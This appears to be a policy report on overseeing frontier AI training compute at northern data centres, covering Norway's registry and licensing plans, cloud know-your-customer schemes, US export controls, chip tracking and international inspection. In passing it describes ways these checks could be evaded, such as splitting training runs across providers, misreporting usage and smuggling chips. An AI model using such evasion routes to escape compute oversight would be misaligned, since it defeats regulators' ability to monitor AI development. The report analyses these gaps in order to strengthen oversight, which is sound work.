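The host also depends less on anyone else's cooperation. Britain could order Nscale to report on what happens at Kvandal, but it would have to trust the report or ask Norway to check it. Norway could send an inspector. Norwegians live next to the buildings and share a power supply with them, so their government also has a democratic claim to set the terms.

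Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins gave an academic version of this view in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024). They expected states with AI compute on their territory to be better placed than other states to impose rules on AI systems.

The Norwegian government has made a similar argument, but mainly about data. *Dokument 8:60 S (2025–2026) om konsesjonssystem for etablering av datasentre* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2025) is a letter to Parliament from Karianne Tung, then the digitalisation minister. She wrote that data centres "on Norwegian soil, under our jurisdiction" would strengthen the country's digital sovereignty, and that Norwegian authorities can and should supervise businesses established in Norway. She also argued that if Europe didn't build enough capacity, companies would build it in countries with different laws, values and security interests.

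Some opposition parties want more control than that. According to Teige (2026, *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans*), the Socialist Left and the Red Party want the authorities to be able to demand Norwegian control of data centres, and the Greens want Norwegian or European ownership. They are mostly worried about sovereignty, security and electricity, so their support for host-country control doesn't mean they want Norway to check which AI models people train there.

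### Norway's register

Norway had few rules specifically for data centres until 1 January 2025, when a new Electronic Communications Act and a data-centre regulation took effect. The telecoms regulator, Nkom, now keeps a national register, which Norway claims is the first in Europe, according to the trade publication DCD (2025).

The regulation, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), requires anyone who sells data-centre services to register, however small the site. For organisations that run a data centre for their own use, it sets a threshold of 0.5 MW of subscribed capacity, the maximum power a site has arranged to draw from the grid. Datacenter Forum's *The new data centre regulation*, a set of slides from Nkom, lists exceptions for the internal data centres of the defence sector, the police and the police security service. At a PUE of 1.4, half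 a megawatt can power about three 72-GPU Nvidia racks, so any frontier cluster is far above the threshold.

Operators have to tell Nkom:

- who they are, where the data centre is, and how to reach a representative who can meet officials in person
- what services they offer, and which Norwegian public bodies are customers
- how much electrical capacity they subscribe to, and roughly what percentage of their power will go to mining cryptocurrency
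- when they expect to start.

Operators must report any changes within two weeks. However, they can start work as soon as they have sent the registration form, without waiting for permission.

Most of the regulation is about security. Operators must assess their risks, control access, keep logs and backups, hold emergency exercises, make sure their suppliers follow the rules, and report serious incidents quickly. Nkom can inspect sites, demand information and issue binding orders. If questions about a site's security remain, it can make the operator pay for an audit by an independent expert.

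Fines can reach 5% of a company's turnover in the last financial year, which may be very little for a new company. Nordscale is only a few months old and had no turnover in 2025, so if it is the registered operator at Kvandal, the maximum fine would be zero. But Nkom can also impose coercive fines to press a company to obey an order. Severe violations can lead to a shutdown, according to Eidissen and Eitrem in *Navigating data center regulation in Norway*.

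Nkom also has some emergency powers. In a crisis it can order operators to run their services with staff and technology in Norway, and after a disruption it can make them restore important customers first. Both powers are meant to keep data centres running, but a government worried about a dangerous AI model would want to shut them down.

The register has at least given Norway a decent count of its data centres. It listed 79 in November 2025. By 5 January 2026 it listed 88, with 54 belonging to commercial operators and 34 for internal use, according to Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* (2026), a report by the parliamentary energy committee. Digi.no's *Datasenterbransjen åpner for strengere kraftkrav* put the number at 113 in the summer. Some of that increase could reflect late registration rather than new buildings.

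Since 1 July 2026, the government has also required operators to keep an up-to-date list of their customers' names, contact details and the location of their equipment. The law firm CMS explains in *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026) that Nkom, the security services, the police and prosecutors can demand information about specified customers, mainly for national security or to prevent and investigate crime. Justice minister Astri Aas-Hansen said this would leave Norway better equipped to handle security threats (Sævold, *Skjerper sikkerhetskrav*, 2026).

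Tung had warned in her letter that publishing customers' names would reveal business secrets and could make data centres targets for spies or saboteurs. The new duty mostly avoids this problem because the names go to the authorities, not the public. An AI reporting rule could work the same way.

### The grid pause and the planned licence

Norway quickly came round to licensing. Schjødt's *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament* describes how Parliament voted down a proposal for a national licence on 12 March 2026. Municipalities therefore still decided whether a data centre could be built, and grid companies whether there was capacity for it. In July, Tung was still rejecting a licence and warning that it might break European Economic Area (EEA) rules, according to Digi.no's *Flere partier krever konsesjonskrav for datasentre* (2026). Torgeir Micaelsen replaced her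 in September.

Statnett paused new reservations for data centres on 9 November and will end the pause by 1 August 2027. Enerdata reported that Statnett also stopped processing new applications for technical approval and pending applications to connect directly to the 420-kilovolt grid. Statnett's reason was that large data centres can change their power use so fast that the grid becomes hard to keep stable.

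The government announced its own measures the same day. It said it aimed to introduce a licence for data centres to keep their growth controlled and as useful to society as possible (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge*, 2026). Terje Aasland, the energy minister, said it was no longer "desirable or possible" to supply every data centre that companies wanted to set up in Norway, according to Norway's News in English's *New data center licensing aims to preserve power supplies* (2026).

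In Norway, connected data centres, reserved grid capacity, the queue for capacity and 18,000 MW of informal enquiries added up to about 32,000 MW, more than the country's peak electricity use of a little over 25,000 MW (Tveitdal, 2026, *Regjeringen vil satse på «samfunnsnyttige» datasentre*).

Data centres can still grow during the pause, because projects that already have the technical approvals can connect. Aasland told Parliament that these could add as much as 900 MW during the pause, more than doubling the 800 MW connected today. If all of that power went to AI sites with a PUE of 1.4, it would support about seven times the IT power that Epoch AI projects for Kvandal at the end of 2026. Many other projects will have to wait. Only 6 of the 24 reservations due before August can go ahead as normal, according to *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen* (Sævold, 2026).

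The licence would cover existing data centres as well as new ones, with transitional rules. For AI oversight, this is the most important part of the plan, because the clusters already running in Norway would otherwise not be covered. Nejad (2026) reported in *Åpner for inngrep i eksisterende datasentre* that Lars Haltbrekken, a Socialist Left member of Parliament, welcomed the licence but wanted every new data centre to wait until it was in place.

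On 3 December five parties, including Labour and the Conservatives, presented a deal on data centres. Teige describes its main points:

- The government will draw up a national plan and study a permit scheme. The Centre Party, which signed the deal, says the study should be ready before the pause ends.
- Grid companies will regularly remove unrealistic projects from the queue, and the government will look at charging a fee for large unused reservations. A developer who gives up on a project would lose the money.
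- The government will study whether data centres should build or pay for new power plants, or free up power from other users, with a view to introducing this in 2027.

Later that day, reports described the Socialist Left and the Greens as part of the wider agreement too. The Red Party wants to go further and stop new grants of power and grid capacity to data centres until the rules are ready. After that, it wants Parliament to consider every project of 25 MW or more.

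As of early December 2026, parliament has not voted on the matter, which is provisionally scheduled for 11 December. The five parties behind the deal have a majority, but a vote for it would commit the government to a study rather than create a licence. In November the government planned to present the main principles in autumn 2027. Unless the government moves faster, the pause will end before a licence can replace it.

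### Rules in other northern countries

Danish law already defines what a socially useful data centre is, according to Tveitdal, and the Norwegian government is considering doing the same. Datacenter Forum reported that a Danish emergency plan for the grid puts data centres at the back of the queue. That is a big change from February 2026, when a Liberal member of the Norwegian energy committee argued against a licence partly because Denmark and Sweden had no similar licence.

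Quebec has the most direct control over new sites. Since 2023, any project that needs 5 MW or more has required approval from the energy minister, who weighs the available power against the project's economic, social and environmental effects. The minister can choose an aluminium smelter or a battery factory over a data centre, or one data centre over another. Norway's grid companies, by contrast, have to offer a connection to everyone who wants one, and have ranked projects by how ready they are for construction.

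Sweden and Finland rely more on ordinary planning rules, taxes and the grid queue. Finland also requires buyers from outside the EU and EEA to get permission from its defence ministry before buying land. The state therefore reviews many foreign developers very early, though only from a military point of view.

Both countries, like Denmark, also apply the EU's energy reporting rules. SANDS's *Data Centre Regulation* explains that the Energy Efficiency Directive includes requirements to report energy use and environmental impact. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power have had to file annual reports covering matters including energy use, water use and waste heat. EU directives of this kind apply in Norway and Iceland only once the EEA countries have agreed to adopt them.

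Iceland's government has a different kind of control because it owns Landsvirkjun, the company that generates most of the country's electricity. The government can keep out a large data centre without a licensing law if Landsvirkjun refuses to sell the centre power.

### How these powers score on the four tasks

The northern hosts are good at finding out that a site exists and bad at finding out what it computes.

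| Task | Norway | Denmark, Sweden and Finland | Iceland | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the site exists | Good: register and grid queue | Good: yearly EU energy reports | Fairly good: large power contracts | Good: approval from 5 MW |
| Knowing its size | Partial: megawatts, not chips | Slightly better: IT power too | Partial: megawatts in the contract | Partial: megawatts requested |
| Knowing what it computes | Poor: mining share, and some customers' names | Poor | Poor | Poor: whether it does blockchain work |
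| Being able to stop it | Good before connection, uncertain after | Mostly before connection | By refusing to sell power | Good before connection |

Norway's register only partly covers size because megawatts are a loose guide to compute. A server with eight H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts. With Epoch AI's 14% added for other equipment, a megawatt of IT power runs about 700 H100s. Epoch AI's projection for Kvandal works out at almost 2,900 H100 equivalents per megawatt because the chips are newer. So two sites with the same entry in the register could differ fourfold in their capacity to train AI. Nkom could fix this by asking for the number and type of chips.

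Norway's register, the EU's energy reports and Quebec's approval process don't cover which AI models a site trains. Neither does Denmark's test, which is whether a data centre is useful to society. Nkom's rules also exclude customers' own servers and the services and apps that run on them, according to Datacenter Forum's *Existing Norwegian data centers have till July to register with Nkom*. In an AI cluster, a regulator would most want to know about those servers and what runs on them.

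The EU's AI Act requires developers who put models on the EU market to notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, wherever they trained them. It doesn't require a data centre in Finland to report what its customers are training.

Norway's customer list probably wouldn't fill the gap well at Kvandal. An official who asked Nordscale about its customers might learn only that Nscale rents the building, and nothing about Microsoft or OpenAI. To find out who trains models there, Norway would need a rule that covers every customer in the chain, down to the final user. The authorities can also ask only about particular customers, which is fine for a criminal investigation but less useful to a regulator that doesn't yet know who the customers are.

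Stopping a site is easier, though the law treats planned and running sites very differently. Since July 2026 Norway's government has been able to order grid companies to prioritise a particular customer for reasons of national security, and other projects may then lose their reservations. But CMS explains that the government can't use this power to take away capacity that a connected customer is already using. To be protected, the customer must have a connection agreement and have started drawing power, so having spent money on a building isn't enough.

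The host's position is therefore strongest just before it connects a site, when the developer has spent a lot and could still lose all of it. After that, Norway would need a serious breach of the security rules, an emergency, or a new law to intervene. The planned licence could serve as that law if it lets the government suspend a site that breaks the licence conditions.

Companies that want to keep growing have another reason to cooperate with the host country. On 2 December Nscale got an option to buy a data-centre project in Bjerkreim, in south-western Norway, which is in the queue for 360 MW of grid capacity. The option depends on getting grid access, which Nscale also needs for its Helgeland project. Even if Norway can't easily take away the power at Kvandal, it can make Nscale's next project much harder, as Nscale knows. This gives Norway considerable informal influence, though less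 over a company that has finished expanding there.

### Cryptocurrency mining as a precedent

Norway already asks private companies about one use of their data centres' computers, although some people might object that this is none of a government's business. The country's data centre register requires an estimate of how much power goes to mining cryptocurrency, and Regjeringen's *Høringsnotat*, the 2024 consultation paper, lists finding the mines as one of the reasons for creating the register. In January 2026 Nkom could tell Parliament that 8 of the 88 registered data centres used between 30% and 100% of their electricity for mining.

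Parliament acted on that distinction in March, when it asked the government to propose a ban on new mining centres. Under the licensing plan, miners are also unlikely to get a licence because the government doesn't think they benefit society. Norway could therefore accept one data centre and refuse another that uses the same amount of power in the same valley, because of what their machines compute.

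Other northern hosts have done this. In 2019 Quebec's energy regulator created a separate class of electricity customer for blockchain computing and set aside 300 MW for it. Landsvirkjun, Iceland's national power company, stopped taking on new cryptocurrency mining customers in 2021, when the country was short of power.

The precedent is quite strong in principle but much weaker as a practical model, because mining is easy to recognise. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do almost nothing else, so an inspector can often identify a mine by looking at the machines. AI chips are more flexible. The same GPUs can train a frontier model one month and answer students' questions the next, and they look the same in both uses.

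Mining rules are also simpler because governments can reject the whole activity. Nobody in Norway is trying to separate good bitcoin mining from bad. The government wants most AI computing, however, and would object to only a little of it. The Centre Party and the Liberals have called for a clear line between mining and data centres that support AI, so that rules aimed at miners don't hold back AI.

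Micaelsen has found it hard to draw a line even for electricity. He told reporters that a data centre that keeps health data and tax services running is clearly useful and one that mines cryptocurrency clearly isn't, but that the exact border between them was difficult to place. A frontier training run would fall somewhere between those two examples, since it could produce a model that Norwegian hospitals use, one that helps criminals break into hospital systems, or both.

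Copying the mining question, by asking operators what share of their power went to training large models, would also give Nkom poor information. A frontier training run might take Kvandal only about a week, or 2% of the year. An operator could truthfully report that 98% of its power went to other work and still have trained one of the most capable models in the world. A better rule would require operators to report, for each run above a certain size, who ordered it, how many chips it used, and how long it lasted.

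Operators may also misreport what their data centres do. The Swedish Tax Agency examined 21 bitcoin mining companies for 2020 to 2023 and found that 18 had given it misleading or incomplete information about their business, which helped them avoid tax. If companies will misdescribe bitcoin mining, which is fairly easy to spot, some would presumably misdescribe AI training. Norway would need inspections or technical checks to verify what operators reported.

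### Would a small regulator know what to look for?

Critics can reasonably say that Nkom, a telecoms regulator in a country of under six million people, would lack the expertise to oversee frontier AI. AI companies can pay far more for the same experts. Nkom also has plenty to do already. In its 2026 risk report, it said that improving security at data centres was particularly important, according to Telecompaper's *Nkom annual risk and vulnerability report highlights data centre sector*.

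But this objection applies to only one of the four tasks, working out what a cluster computes. That takes AI expertise, for instance to read usage records and judge whether a customer has split one big training run into several smaller ones to stay under a threshold. The other three tasks, finding a site, measuring its power and disconnecting it, are jobs for planners, electrical engineers and lawyers, and Norway has plenty of those.

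Nkom doesn't have to employ all of those experts itself. It can already order an independent security audit and make the operator pay for it, and Eidissen and Eitrem note that it can charge the industry fees to cover the cost of regulation. Parliament could extend the audit power from security to AI training. Auditors who understand frontier training and don't also depend on AI companies for work would be hard to find, and a small country might have to borrow them from abroad.

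Norway has started to connect AI regulation with data-centre regulation. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 2 2025* (2025), a letter setting out Nkom's tasks, covers both enforcement of the AI Act and possible changes to the data-centre rules. But the AI Act leaves supervision of the most capable general-purpose models mainly to the European Commission, so Nkom may not learn much about frontier training from enforcing it.

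Motive could be a bigger problem than expertise. Norway regulates power carefully because shortages hurt Norwegians. If someone trained a dangerous model at Kvandal, the harm could fall on people anywhere, and fewer than one in a thousand people worldwide live in Norway. Norway would still get the local jobs and tax revenue. In *Norge trenger datasentre*, the governing Labour Party (Arbeiderpartiet) lists AI development among the benefits it wants from licensed data centres, and says it will consider state ownership of especially useful projects. Part-ownership would give the government a better view of what happens inside, but also a financial reason not to shut a site down.

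A host might also worry that strict rules would send developers to another country. Norway's data-centre industry seems fairly relaxed about the measures so far. It supports a fee for reservations, and Jóhannesson, the head of its association, doesn't object in principle to ranking projects by how useful they are to society. But these rules are about who gets electricity, and an AI developer might react differently if Norway asked to see its training records.

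## The case for oversight through the operator's home country and chip exports

Norway can check that a data centre exists, but it would struggle to learn what people compute there. The companies that could provide this information are often headquartered abroad. A cloud company has to bill its customers, so it knows who rents its chips and for how long. Its home government can order it to keep records of this and hand them over. The company can also cut off a single customer, which Norway can't do by shutting off a data centre's power.

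Many of the largest data centres run by foreign companies have US operators, so giving oversight to the operator's home country would let the United States oversee them. The United States also has influence over sites that other countries' companies run, because American firms design most advanced AI chips and US export law still applies to those chips abroad. It could therefore oversee much of the world's AI computing by dealing with a few large companies. The rules could be the same in Narvik, Quebec and Texas, so a developer couldn't avoid them by choosing a host country with weaker laws.

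Google's campus at Hamina in Finland is the easiest site to oversee from the operator's home country. Google runs the site and designs many of its own AI chips, so a single order to its headquarters in California could cover everything it does at Hamina. Finland could pass a law to get the same information, but every other host country would have to pass its own.

### The study of 775 data centres

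Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far American jurisdiction reaches through the companies that run data centres. They searched 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them, excluding the United States. The projects, worth $360 billion in total, include existing and planned data centres, supercomputers and cloud services.

The researchers collected the data in 2024, stopping in the third quarter. For each country, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether it had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres or supercomputers. If the answer was unclear, they searched Google and industry databases themselves. They recorded 26 facts about each project, including its cost and operator, using the news articles, government announcements and industry reports that Perplexity found rather than its summaries.

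They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there, but not if it only lent money or supplied hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
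| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but theirs were the expensive ones. As operators, funders, owners or hardware suppliers, US companies had a part in 68% of all investment and 93% of AI investment. Every AI project with public information about its GPUs used American designs.

To estimate American reach worldwide, Richardson and colleagues took a figure from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, who put 54% of the world's computing capacity in the United States. The other 46% is abroad, and US companies operate 48% of that if investment is a fair guide to capacity:

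0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

So the United States could claim authority over about 76% of world capacity. With the 56% share for AI projects, the answer is 80%.

### How much to trust the 76%

For northern sites, the 48% figure is more relevant than the 76%. Data centres on American soil account for 54 of the 76 percentage points, so the total would be above half even if US companies ran nothing abroad. The 48% figure also has several problems.

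The biggest uncertainty is the 36% of investment with no known operator, all of which the calculation treats as non-American. Where Richardson and colleagues knew the operator, US companies had about 75% of the investment (48 out of 64). If they had the same share of the unknown part, American reach would rise to 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.75), or about 88%. That is probably too high, because a press release is more likely to mention Microsoft than a little-known local firm.

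The estimate of US reach is probably too high because China publishes little about its computing, so the dataset is likely to leave out many sites that no US company runs. If a full count cut the American share of capacity abroad from 48% to 30%, total US reach would still be 68%, but only because so much capacity is in the United States.

The search question may also have skewed the sample. Governments use "sovereign compute" to mean computing they want under national control, and the projects were split fairly evenly between private, public and mixed ownership. Private companies build most large data centres, so the dataset probably has too many government projects and too few ordinary commercial ones.

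Money is also only a rough stand-in for compute. A dollar bought less computing in 2020 than in 2024, and construction costs vary between countries. Some of the money was for projects that companies had only planned, and 12% of all projects had run into delays, cancellations or other serious trouble. The 80% figure for AI is weaker still, because Synergy's 54% covers all very large data centres, not just those for AI.

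The data are also old for such a fast-growing industry. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at a single site was doubling every ten months. If that has continued, the record has grown about sixfold since the researchers stopped collecting data, and a few huge new sites could have changed the shares a lot.

Norway was one of only five countries in the results with both American and Chinese operators, along with Chile, Kenya, Namibia and Saudi Arabia. US companies typically had more of the investment in these countries. But China could still claim authority over some of the computing in Norway, so oversight by the operator's home country wouldn't always mean American oversight there.

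Kvandal would be hard to classify. Nscale is British, so on that basis the site would fall outside the American share. But Microsoft could also count as an operator if it sells cloud services from the chips it rents.

Based on the study, US companies probably run about half of the large-scale computing outside the United States, and perhaps a larger share of the AI computing. That gives the US government a lot of influence, but there are still many sites it can't reach through their operators.

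### Asking cloud companies to check their customers

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out AI chips. Microsoft had already suggested something similar. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI compute, and Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy.

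The scheme would work like this:

1. The government sets a threshold, in total calculations, and updates it as training methods improve.
2. Cloud companies verify the identity of customers who might cross it and keep records of how much they use.
3. They report customers who match the government's description of high risk.
4. The government can tell them to refuse a customer or cut one off.

A cloud company can estimate how much computing a customer has done largely from its bills, without looking at the customer's code or data. At a third of its peak speed, an H100 does about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations an hour. A frontier training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take about 42 million chip-hours, or 20,000 H100s running for 88 days, which would be noticeable on a bill.

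Egan and Heim advised against a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese customers. The United States can't take back an exported chip or control what its owner does with it, but a rented chip provides compute only while the rental lasts, and the cloud company can see how much the customer uses. A ban could also push Chinese developers towards suppliers that Washington has no influence over.

*Governing Through the Cloud* developed the idea in 2024, comparing cloud companies to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and turn some people away. According to the paper, a cloud company can probably tell a large training run from inference with data it already has. But to check what data a model learned from, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, it would need access to the customer's code and data. So it could tell a regulator that someone had trained a very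 large model, but not whether the model was dangerous.

These records would be more useful at Kvandal than Norway's customer list, because the US government could ask Microsoft directly whether it was passing chips on to OpenAI.

The scheme has two gaps. A developer could split a training run between several cloud companies so that none of them saw all of it, which is why Egan and Heim wanted those companies to work with each other and the government. The second gap, which is harder to close, is that some of the biggest AI developers own their data centres and would be checking themselves. Both papers suggest applying the rules to in-house computing too, but Google's record of its own training runs isn't an independent check on Google. A Finnish inspector at Google's Hamina data centre might be more useful than another report from the company.

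### How much of this is now law?

The first attempt to put customer checks into law failed. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished its rule on customer checks.

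A narrower version, the Commerce Department's export rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the site will provide a lot of compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres must investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers.

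The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's points are its peak speed, in trillions of calculations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 points, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

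That is very low, about 0.3% of the capacity Epoch AI projects for Kvandal at the end of 2026. A frontier training run on 760 H100s at a third of their peak speed would take more than six years. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several sites.

The rule partly follows the 2023 proposal. It has a threshold and customer checks, and officials consider licence applications case by case instead of refusing them all. But the test is mainly about nationality, so an American or Norwegian company could train the most dangerous model in the world at Kvandal without triggering the licence requirement. The one exemption based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that determine what people see on social media.

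The United States now has customer checks for data centres abroad, which are meant to keep compute from China. They could also be a useful start for AI oversight. A data centre that already has to track who owns its customers and how much compute they get could report large training runs with little extra work, but the government would have to decide that it wanted those reports.

### How US rules follow a chip abroad

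American export law covers shipments from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also applies to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan can therefore be subject to US rules even if it ships directly to Narvik.

If a shipment needs a licence, American officials can refuse to grant it or attach conditions. They might limit who can use the chips, require regular reports, or ask for permission to inspect the site. Under the new rule, a data centre's owner or operator may also need a licence if, years after delivery, the centre starts renting more than the threshold amount to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.

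US officials can't enter a data centre in Norway to enforce the rule, so their main threat is to cut off future supplies. Data centres already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

That is a serious threat to a company like Nscale, which needs more than 30,000 Rubin chips for Kvandal in 2027, but less so to a company that already has all the chips it wants. The host country's influence through the grid also weakens once a company stops expanding. But chips become outdated much faster than power lines, so an operator who wants to stay at the frontier has to buy new chips from the supplier every few years.

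Smuggling limits what export controls can do. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Hiding a frontier cluster in Norway would be much harder, because the cluster would need a grid connection. But Norwegian officials would have no reason to know which chips had arrived legally unless somebody told them.

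### The position of the northern countries

As of early December 2026, most shipments of AI chips to Norway, Sweden, Finland, Iceland and Canada don't seem to need a US licence. These countries aren't in the groups that US law treats as high risk, or among the five countries that the November rule added because of smuggling risk (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil).

Iceland nearly faced stricter chip export rules than Norway, Sweden, Finland and Canada. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips worldwide but largely exempted 18 allies, including those four countries but not Iceland. Iceland would have had a national limit of roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and formally rescinded it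 in November 2026, without having enforced it.

This freedom makes it harder to use export controls to oversee northern sites. American officials can't impose licence conditions on a shipment that doesn't need a licence. As a result, Washington has the least detailed control over chips in the countries it trusts most.

A company with headquarters in China needs a licence to get advanced chips for a data centre in Norway or Iceland, just as it would for one in China. Any northern data centre, whoever owns it, also comes under the new rule if it rents enough compute to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them or requiring licences for chips.

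| Site | American influence through the operator or tenant | American influence through the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google's campus at Hamina | Strong, because Google runs it | Adds little |
| Kvandal | Indirect: Nscale is British, but the tenant is probably Microsoft | Fairly strong while Nscale needs new Nvidia chips |
| A Chinese operator in Norway | None | Licence needed for advanced chips |
| A Chinese operator in Inner Mongolia | None | Can restrict new chips, but can't control those already there |

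Home-country oversight of Kvandal would therefore need Britain and the United States to cooperate, even before Norway had a say.

### Nvidia's own conditions

Nvidia has started to set conditions for neoclouds, which are cloud companies, such as Nscale, that mainly rent out AI chips. These conditions go further than what the law requires of a northern buyer.

On 30 November Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which can track chips, and that it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It hasn't given a start date (Voltgrid News, 2026, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*).

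Nvidia also reportedly wants neoclouds to give it a list of their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, adds that Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre is late. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that Nvidia has told foreign cloud companies to get at least 51% of their revenue from outside China.

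If these reports are right, Nvidia may soon know more about Kvandal's customers than the Norwegian government does. Buyers have a strong reason to cooperate because they are competing for scarce chips. But Nvidia hasn't published its terms for customer lists, so outsiders can't check whether it applies them fairly. It also has a reason to be lenient with big customers, since it makes money by selling them chips. And its terms don't cover data centres that use only Google's or Amazon's chips.

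### A law on chip location

No US law yet requires companies to check where exported AI chips are, but that could change within weeks. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require some form of tracking. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, endorsed the measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026).

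The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March covers advanced chips going to any foreign country, not only risky ones. If Congress keeps that wording, the law would apply to chips sent to Norway, Iceland and Canada. The text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement, so chips that arrive at Kvandal early in 2027 might not be covered.

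The department could choose between inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips. These options differ a lot in strength. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the bill calls the inspections "periodic", which doesn't mean unannounced, so a smuggler could have time to move the evidence.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's plan to require its own tracking tool makes Foster's account more believable.

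Tracking chips would help show that a site exists and how many chips it has, but it wouldn't show what those chips compute. The chip count would fill a gap in Norway's register, which records megawatts but not chips.

### Objections to depending on Washington

Many governments want data centres on their own soil so that they don't depend on another country's laws. The European Commission treats domestic data centres and clouds as essential to European sovereignty, and Karianne Tung made much the same argument in Norway. If the United States then oversees those sites through Google or Microsoft, the host has given up land and electricity for little sovereignty. Richardson and colleagues agree that building locally doesn't guarantee control, and that countries with few alternatives may have to follow American rules.

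A more practical objection is that US priorities differ from other countries'. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as protecting US national security and says the Treasury and the National Security Council were behind it. Norway might worry just as much about a dangerous model from an American company. The United States would then have to restrain one of its most valuable firms on behalf of a foreign country. Norway would have a similar conflict of interest if it bought a share in a data centre, but far less money would be at stake.

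American policy has also been unstable. Since October 2023 the US government has ordered reports on foreign customers' training runs and issued rules for a worldwide licensing system, then abandoned both. Norway's data-centre policy has changed quickly too, but Norwegian voters have some say over it.

Defenders of the American approach can reply that imperfect oversight is better than none. Norway doesn't currently know what Kvandal's customers will train, and it wouldn't find out by refusing American help. Richardson and colleagues also suggest that a country may reasonably accept some foreign authority in return for a data centre that works well. They expect that Washington will have to negotiate its claims with host countries, as it did after the CLOUD Act, a US law on access to data that American companies store abroad.

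Norway could also get more out of the arrangement by using its planned licence to require operators to give Nkom the same customer information that they give Nvidia or the US government. Norway then wouldn't have to trust Washington to pass the information on, and the extra cost would be small because the companies would already have collected it.

That wouldn't help with China. In July Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip bills into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). Export controls may slow the growth of Chinese clusters, but they also encourage Chinese companies to use Chinese suppliers' chips, which Washington can't track or withhold. And China has little reason to let American officials check a data centre in Inner Mongolia under a system the United States designed to hold China back.

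## The case for international inspection

Between them, Norway and the United States could find out nearly everything about Kvandal. Norwegian officials can enter the building, and American officials can ask Microsoft what it runs there. That is enough for people who trust both governments. But suppose China agreed to limit its AI training in exchange for the same limit on American companies. To check what those companies were doing near Narvik, China would have to rely on Microsoft, the US government and Norway, an American ally in NATO.

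The United States would be in an even weaker position in Inner Mongolia. If a Chinese company runs a data centre there, China is both the host country and the operator's home country, so oversight by either would mean the Chinese government reporting on itself.

### Why rivals would want more than reports

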